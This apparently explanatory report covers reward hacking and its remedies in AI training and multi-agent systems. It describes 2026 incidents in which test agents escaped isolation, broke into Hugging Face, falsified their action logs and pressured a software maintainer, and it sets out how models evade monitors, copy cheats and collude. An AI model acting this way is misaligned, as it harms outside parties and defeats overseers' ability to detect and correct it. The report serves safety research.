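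The hacking left the model worse on a health benchmark than it was before training. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searched the training logs for the start of hacking without knowing what they had planted. It compared early answers with late ones, much as Uber compares an account with its own past behaviour. In five of the six runs, its best version came within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three runs. A steady rise in self-praise is easier to recognise than self-praise in a single answer, which may look harmless.

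A loophole does not always lead to cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat on these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one programming problem don't readily cheat on others. The small model that learned to praise itself belonged to the same family, but it only had to change its wording, which is probably easier to find by chance than a programming exploit.

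### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents' environments from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown weakness in an internal service to get online, where they found exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

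OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. But two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' transcripts and think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack.

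These agents hardly needed an answer key because, according to Greenblatt (2026), they developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating. So they looked for ways to mislead the scorer, including changing the records of their own actions. Expecting this check discouraged simple cheating, but it also led them towards reward tampering.

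The reports differ on how successful the tampering was. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both may be right if they are referring to different records.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The deterrence condition predicts something like this. If honest work on a task earns no reward and failed cheating carries no further penalty, cheating has the higher expected reward at any detection rate below 100%.

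Impossible tasks were only one cause of the cheating. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by observing its outputs. The agent gained access to the program, copied it and received the reward, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI says that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through.

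OpenAI had also patched the internal service shortly before the break-in, after agents took control of it in an earlier test. The company removed a shared login and blocked the vulnerable parts on 5 and 6 July, then restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages through the same service, and they soon found another way out. The tests had not used OpenAI's customer-facing instructions or software, which reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments afterwards.

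### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

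In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the misbehavior. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

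Less dramatic cheating is routine in such tests. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's own account to find the loopholes it used.

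### How far a search can go

Searching for loopholes before training removes only those the search can find, and training may involve many more attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 5,000 succeeds through a loophole in software that all the tasks share. A hack agent that makes 1,000 attempts at that rate has an 18% chance of finding it. A training step with 25,000 attempts, like Xiaomi's, would find it about five times on average, and training would then make similar attempts more likely. A good hack agent should succeed more often per attempt, because it looks only for loopholes. But it also needs to be at least as capable as the model in training, which is difficult when that model is the developer's best.

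Blocking one way of cheating may also lead the model to try another. MIRI reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that stores software projects, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. This is why *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, calls for continually reviewing samples and discovering hacks. Uber's analysts similarly have to replace their fraud rules every few weeks. Unlike Uber, which can't make a driver forget a trick, an AI developer can stop training, repair the environment and return to an earlier version of the model.

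Sealing off the environment protects against unknown loopholes better than patching known ones, but it makes the test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It now plans to set finer-grained limits on access and monitor runs live, which would limit the harm from a loophole nobody had found.

Developers should also look for tasks that can't be completed honestly, since these seem to provoke much of the worst behaviour. When a task has a published repair, Xiaomi checks that the repair passes the tests in eight repeated runs, which at least proves that a solution exists. When no solution is known, a developer could give the model some reward for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. But the developer would have to verify those reports, or the model might learn to call every hard task impossible.

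## Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating

No search finds every loophole, so a developer also has to respond to cheating that appears during training. Xiaomi withheld the reward from attempts that a grader had confirmed as cheating. A harsher response is to subtract points whenever a monitor flags an attempt. The monitor is then like a platform's fraud detector, and the lost points are the penalty in the deterrence condition. But Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can learn to evade a monitor when developers train against it.

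In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated which penalties work despite this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, in three settings where it could cheat, and ran each condition ten times.

### Why simple penalties failed

In the main setting, the model writes programs to solve medium and hard exercises. It earns 3 points if the program passes the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. A loophole lets it replace the tests with its own. Each training step uses 16 attempts at each of 16 exercises, and a run lasts 400 steps. Wong and colleagues counted a run as cheating if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's success rate fell below half its original level.

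Without a monitor, the model cheated in all ten runs. The researchers then tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on examples of deception and flattery from unrelated datasets. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that reads the finished answer and rates how strongly it looks like cheating. Whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, the model lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests.

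In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at honest programming than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

### What a hack earns

Wong and colleagues work out the incentives for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them in nine cases out of ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

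By the time cheating typically breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the exercises honestly. An honest attempt earns 3.5 points if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, and the monitor wrongly penalises one in ten:

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The paper describes these false alarms as affecting correct attempts, but the result is 1.25 only if they affect failed honest attempts as well.

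If the monitor is right with probability *a* on both hacks and honest attempts, a hack earns 3.5 − 3*a* on average and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 3(1 − *a*). The two are equal when *a* is 0.825, so honest attempts earn more only if the monitor is right more than 82.5% of the time. This break-even accuracy is this reference's own calculation, as are the other sums below that extend the paper's.

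Real monitors don't make both kinds of error equally often, so their recall and false positive rate say more than their accuracy. These are the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, with the earnings they imply:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
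| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The judge's accuracy is above 82.5%, yet cheating yields slightly more reward than honest work, because much of that accuracy comes from recognising honest answers. With a 3-point penalty and a 35% success rate, honest work yields more reward only if a monitor's recall exceeds its false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The judge's gap is just under that threshold and the probe's is far below it. Both would have been too weak even if the model had never learned to evade them.

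### Random and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues made the monitors with random errors by flipping some of the correct labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models also did at least as well at honest programming. That standard was easy for the 70% monitor to meet, since the real monitors failed in most runs and the table suggests that cheating should have increased the model's reward.

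The pattern of a monitor's errors matters because training favours the kinds of hack that earn the most. Suppose a monitor misses one hack in ten at random. Every kind of hack then earns 0.8 on average, so the model gains nothing by switching between them. Now suppose the monitor always catches nine kinds of hack and always misses the tenth. The nine earn 0.5 each and the tenth earns 3.5, so training makes the tenth more common. The monitor catches 90% of hacks at first, but its recall falls towards zero as the tenth kind replaces the others.

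In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a tiny model questions such as what colour a banana is. The model earned a full point for the right answer and an unintended 0.1 for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged only the first three words. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

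Testing a monitor before training can't show how its errors will interact with what the model learns. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that had performed similarly before training, and the more capable ones generally kept more of their accuracy during it. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test exercises with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with the original judge, Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before rating helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

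Replacing the judge after training may not reveal the problem either. In three runs, the accuracy of Qwen3 235B dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training also dropped, by 30 to 34%. Using several judges therefore helps less than expected if they share weaknesses.

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on actual cheating from three earlier runs of the programming task. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none of them cheated. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but its readings became less reliable during them, much as the original probe's had. This remedy requires a developer to let some runs cheat first and then repeat the training.

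### Larger penalties

Raising the penalty lowers the accuracy a monitor needs, just as a longer suspension lowers the detection rate a platform needs. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, equal to and double the 3 points for passing the tests. With random errors and a 35% success rate, the incentives would be:

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for honesty to pay better |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points | even 100% is too low |
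| 3 points | 82.5% |
| 6 points | 66% |

With the smallest penalty, a hack that the monitor always catches still earns 2 points, while an honest attempt earns 1.55 on average. This fits the experiments, where small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating. In those runs, the models did not need to evade the monitor because cheating earned more than honest attempts despite the penalty.

Larger penalties suppressed cheating more but made evasion more likely. Wong and colleagues compared the designs by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. A higher ratio was correlated with less cheating (−0.65). It was also correlated with more learned evasion of the probe, but much more weakly (a magnitude of 0.24).

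If the penalty is too large, the model may also stop trying to solve the exercise. The researchers tested a version in which the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion, so that almost every answer lost something. When they doubled the penalty's weight, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers. These lost almost no points, whereas an honest attempt at a hard exercise would probably fail and might lose points as well. A platform would have a similar problem if it fined drivers a little for every trip that looked slightly odd, because some would stop driving.

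In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up cheating, but the probe got worse at detecting it. At first the probe flagged about 60% of the model's attempts, all wrongly, and by the end it flagged almost none. Wong and colleagues found that its recall on known cheats had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer could not have seen this from the model's answers, so anyone who penalises a model this way needs to keep a set of known cheats and test the monitor on it again after training.

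### Leaving flagged attempts out

Screening leaves a flagged attempt out of training instead of punishing it. The model gains nothing from the hack, but it also gets no signal that hacking is bad. A false alarm removes only one training example.

Screening can fail even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to screen out every hack, but the model still cheated in four of the ten runs. They had defined a hack as an answer that replaced the tests and did not really solve the exercise. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the exercise stayed in training and earned full reward. Failed attempts to replace the tests stayed in too, so the model could learn to replace the tests without training on any hacks. A penalty on the hacks would have discouraged this habit.

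Screening had one clear advantage with imperfect monitors: the researchers found no screened runs in which the model learned to evade the probe. In some of those runs, the model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

### Easier problems

The incentives also depend on how often honest work succeeds. For a monitor with random errors and a 3-point penalty, the break-even accuracy is 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the share of exercises the model solves honestly. Wong and colleagues put together three sets of exercises of the same size:

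| Exercises | Solved before training | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 81% |
| Easy | 49% | 75.5% |

Even without a monitor, only 60% of the runs on the easy set cheated, compared with 100% on the hard set. The easy runs that did cheat began cheating about 70 steps later on average. The researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to see whether cheating was just slow to appear, but little changed.

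The break-even formula can't explain this result, because without a monitor a hack always earns the maximum. A more likely explanation is that training compares attempts at the same exercise. If 15 honest attempts fail and one hack succeeds, training strongly reinforces the hack. If the honest attempts also succeed, the hack scores no better than they do, so training doesn't favour it.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested the role of scarce rewards more directly. It gave two other small models programming exercises and let them rewrite the tests. Both models first tried to cheat and mostly failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the tests they had written. After about 10 steps they turned to honest work, which rarely succeeded on hard exercises. After about 25 steps they went back to cheating, this time successfully.

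When Wu and Tang used easier exercises, one model kept working honestly, but the other, which still solved fewer of them, returned to cheating. They then kept the exercises the same and limited how many correct answers could count in each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. Since the difficulty did not change, this is good evidence that models cheat when honest work earns too little reward.

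Developers usually want a model to learn to solve hard exercises, but training on easy ones did not hurt in these experiments. Models trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test exercises than models trained on the hard set, even when both had cheated. A developer could also start with easy exercises and add harder ones as the model improves, which should keep honest success common throughout training.

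### Better designs in two other settings

Wong and colleagues then combined what they had learned. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, and used either a probe with screening or a more capable judge with a penalty.

The first test used medical questions. The model earned a full point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. Without a monitor, it learned to flatter patients. The simple probe did nothing to prevent this. The improved design with a probe cut the cheating rate by 22 percentage points, roughly to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by about 1 point. The improved judge reduced cheating equally well without lowering performance.

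In a test before training, the improved probe wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers, compared with 10% at a stricter setting, but its recall was 75% rather than 18%. A ride-hailing platform that suspended everyone it flagged could not tolerate so many false positives. When flagged answers are screened out of training instead, the errors only waste many good training examples.

The third setting shows the cost of suppressing cheating more clearly. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. Doubling the points for the number of facts led it to invent them. The improved judge reduced cheating by 86 percentage points, but the biographies were still less accurate than those of a model trained without the loophole:

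| Training | Share of claims that checked out |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Without the loophole | 49% |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 11% |
| With the loophole, simple judge | 9% |
| With the loophole, improved judge | 32% |

The improved probe lowered cheating by only 9 points. It caught 68% of hacks in an earlier test, but only about 30% of those that appeared when the model began cheating in training. Easier biographies and screening also made the probe's results slightly worse, so these remedies don't help in every case.

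Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully eliminated cheating without affecting performance. They studied one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Why penalties worked in Countdown-Code

Penalties worked much better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The task is a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each once. The model receives one file with the numbers and another with the test, and returns both, so it can cheat by changing the test or the problem. The reward depends on the returned test, while the researchers check separately whether the model solved the original problem.

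Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. That was enough for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to cheat on more than 96% of problems by the end of reinforcement learning. Without the worked solutions, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then penalised the cheating. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned nothing, and a cheating solution earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the size of the penalty. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, the larger ones worked better, and the model continued to improve at the game. Warnings in the instructions also suppressed cheating, but the model's honest success rate fell to about 40% with a mild warning and to zero with a strict one.

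The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the game. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the share of apparently successful answers that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. On exercises from LeetCode, it fell from 14% to 3%. But the HumanEval share was only 3% before any of this training, so the penalty did not undo all the harm.

Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy. A developer has to check the examples only once, but removing them helps only if the model learned to cheat from them. The model in Wong and colleagues' experiments discovered its loopholes without any such examples, so there would have been nothing to remove.

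The penalties worked largely because detection was reliable. A model can cheat in this game only by changing a file improperly, so comparing the files before and after catches every hack. If the monitor never misses, a penalty of 0.75 means honest work earns more reward than cheating once the model solves more than 25% of the problems. With a penalty of 0.25, it would have to solve more than 75%. The model could solve about 78%, so honest work was a realistic alternative even with the smaller penalty.

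Ward and colleagues tested incomplete detection in the same game. Their monitor caught every answer that replaced the test with a trivial one, but no other kind of cheating. A penalty eliminated the kind the monitor caught, but another kind rose from 1.6% of answers before reinforcement learning to about 26%. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues used a different model from Khalifa and colleagues, but the game and the preparatory training were nearly the same, so the incomplete monitor is the most plausible reason for the different result.

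A monitor can also read the model's internal activity, which is more complex than comparing files. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with three known loopholes. They prepared a monitor of this kind with invented examples of those loopholes, including cases where the writer considered cheating and decided against it. In a test on 553 answers from a model that had learned to cheat, the monitor caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms.

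With a penalty based on this monitor, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, even after twice the usual training. The model also gave more successful honest answers than one trained without a monitor. A simpler probe trained on the same examples did about as well. This suggests that having examples of the right kinds of cheating mattered more than the monitor's design, which would also explain why Wong and colleagues had better results with a probe trained on cheating from their own task.

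The penalty's effect depends on how it enters training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried adding the monitor's score to the quantity that training minimises, instead of lowering the reward. Their main monitor then suppressed cheating at first but failed in all three runs as training continued. By the end, it no longer flagged even known hacks.

Ward and colleagues don't use penalties. They add two small sets of parameters to the model, let flagged attempts change only one of them, and delete that set after training. Since the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the model earns no extra reward by evading it. In the number game, with the same incomplete monitor, this brought every kind of cheating close to zero. In a version of the game without loopholes, the share of problems the model solved rose by about 16 percentage points.

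## Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Penalties and screening change a model during training. But developers now often run many agents together, and an agent that reads other agents' work can learn a cheat from it without further training.

Several agents may misbehave at once because one copied another's cheat, because they agreed to act together (collusion), or because each did its own part and nobody checked the whole. These cases can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

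Agents can behave alike without any contact because they run on the same model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made them crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. A study of whether agents copy each other therefore has to rule out similarity that comes from sharing a model.

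### Testing whether agents copy a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for instance, its program returned the expected wrong answer.

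Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents across six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

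These two figures seem to come from live teams whose members all worked on the same problem. A problem that invites cheating would produce both the first cheat and the later ones, even if nobody copied anything. Vaid therefore also planted records, giving agents on the same model and the same problems records that differed in only one respect. In one of these experiments, he varied the number of accepted cheats:

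| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, although for Luna the effect is smaller than the gap between 4% and 94%. Luna's 44% cheating rate without any example probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, which is also 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

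Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. He controlled 65 agents in each network, one that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

Copying can't account for all of the cheating. In the first round, 11% of the 191 uncontrolled agents cheated, but at most six (about 3%) could see the planted cheat, so most of the cheaters had another reason. They may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. On the networks' other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even next to the planted cheater,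 so the spread depends heavily on the task.

### Why rejecting a cheat protected so little

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

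Other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Even an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents also had little to lose by copying a rejected cheat, because in most of the experiments the automatic check rejected every correct program too.

Agents cheated more when the record marked a cheat as accepted. They seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and some cited it in their written reasoning. Acceptance also made warnings from honest teammates less effective. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, but he did not test this.

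The habit of cheating lasted mainly within the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### When a copied cheat dies out

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained small models until they hacked their tests, then showed those models' programs to other agents as examples. With ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 used a hack in 85% of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Vaid had found that the Claude model he tested was the most resistant, so a model's resistance in one experiment is a poor guide to its resistance in another. But even GPT-5.5 hacked the test in up to 30% of cases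 when its first attempt failed and it could try again.

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for a cheat to spread. Each agent sees *k* programs that passed the test. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a hack, and *u* its chance of passing when none is. If a small share *x* of the passing programs are hacks, an agent sees *kx* of them on average and cheats with a probability of about *kθx*. The share of hacks among the next set of passing programs is then about *kθx*/*u*, so cheating grows if

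*R* = *kθ*/*u* > 1.

Suppose agents see five programs and θ is 10%. On an easy task where *u* is 80%, honest solutions displace the cheat from the examples, so *R* is 0.6 and the cheat dies out. On a hard task where *u* is 30%, *R* is 1.7 and the cheat spreads. Easier problems also reduced cheating when Wong and colleagues trained a single model.

### Agreeing to act together

Agents can copy another agent's cheating without any agreement between them. In one of Vaid's experiments, 53 of 84 agents cheated after the cheater endorsed its method in a chat message, and 54 of 84 cheated without the message.

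*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes behavior closer to an agreement between agents. In competitive games, agents built on a range of models accepted a tool for secret coordination, often while acknowledging that it was unfair to the other players.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and the agents could send only 200 at a time, so they should always have rejected the work. But the reward favoured accepting, and many pairs began to accept unchecked work. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and changed one condition at a time.

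Even after the agents were told that the reward had stopped, pairs running on three models still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56%, 97% and 100% of episodes, respectively. Replacing one partner stopped this when there was no reward, but it often returned when the reward was in place. Erasing both agents' memories ended it, as did letting them send complete logs, after which they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

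Only some of these pairs explicitly agreed, and no GPT-6 Luna pair did. In other pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule. The study therefore shows collusion in some pairs and something closer to a shared bad habit in the rest.

Drivers used forums and messaging groups both to learn how to fake trips, which they could do alone, and to agree on a time to log off together. Agents in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In Vaid's teams, agents didn't have to post anything, because the shared record showed every agent's method to its teammates.

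### Neglecting to check

A team can produce a bad result even if no agent cheats. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the others cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

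A team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents usually made worse choices for patients than a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models tested, at 3 points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

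Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice missed patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, so these figures don't prove cause.

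They then tried changing how the teams worked. A safety lead was one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anyone's code. A safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
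| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document worked best together, and neither was reliable alone. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility didn't reliably help either. All the models were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently.

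The agents in that study shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different user and had to share a resource with the others. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a common budget for AI use that was too small for all of them. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

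The failures in these experiments were mostly poor coordination and partly neglect, and no agent copied a cheat or conspired. When the agents placed group orders, the agent that checked out had usually been sent the relevant request, but had it in view in only 47–67% of cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. Other failures were conflicts between users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

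A team lead helped with the shared budget, but restricting checkout to a lead made almost no difference to the group orders. Appointing a lead also requires somebody with authority over all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

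### What a monitor of single agents can catch

A monitor that examines one agent at a time can catch a copied cheat, because the cheat is in that agent's own code. Vaid's reviewer rejected 171 of 172. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions. Such a monitor doesn't stop the spread, though, if other agents can still read what it rejected. Testing an agent alone before release is even less useful, since Luna's 7% was little guide to how it would behave in a team.

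Collusion is much harder to see in one agent's messages. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some members secretly pushed for a particular decision. In 57% of attempts, none of those members argued for it publicly before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every member's public position caught only 5% of attempts when limited to a 1% false positive rate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases.

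Rose and colleagues read each agent's internal activity and combine the results across the group, much as platforms use graphs to connect suspicious accounts. Their detectors separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly in several tests. But Mohsin and Rahman found that such detectors mostly detect that an agent was told to collude. Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of agents that received the same instruction but refused. A probe trained on agents' free choices was better at recognising the decision to collude, but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate.

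Monitoring agents individually may not reveal neglect. Each programmer in the sepsis team could finish the assigned module correctly while the complete program sent sick patients home. To find and correct that failure, someone has to run the whole program on real cases and have the authority to change it.

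## Where drivers and learning agents differ

Some problems with rewards are the same for drivers and AI models. Computer scientists have worked out when a proxy is safe to reward, and economists have studied employees whose pay depends on only part of their job. But the economists' remedies depend on how people respond to pay, and models do not always respond to rewards in the same way.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

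Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how an agent behaves in every situation. Let *J*₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′).

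An agent that switches from π to π′ then scores better and does worse.

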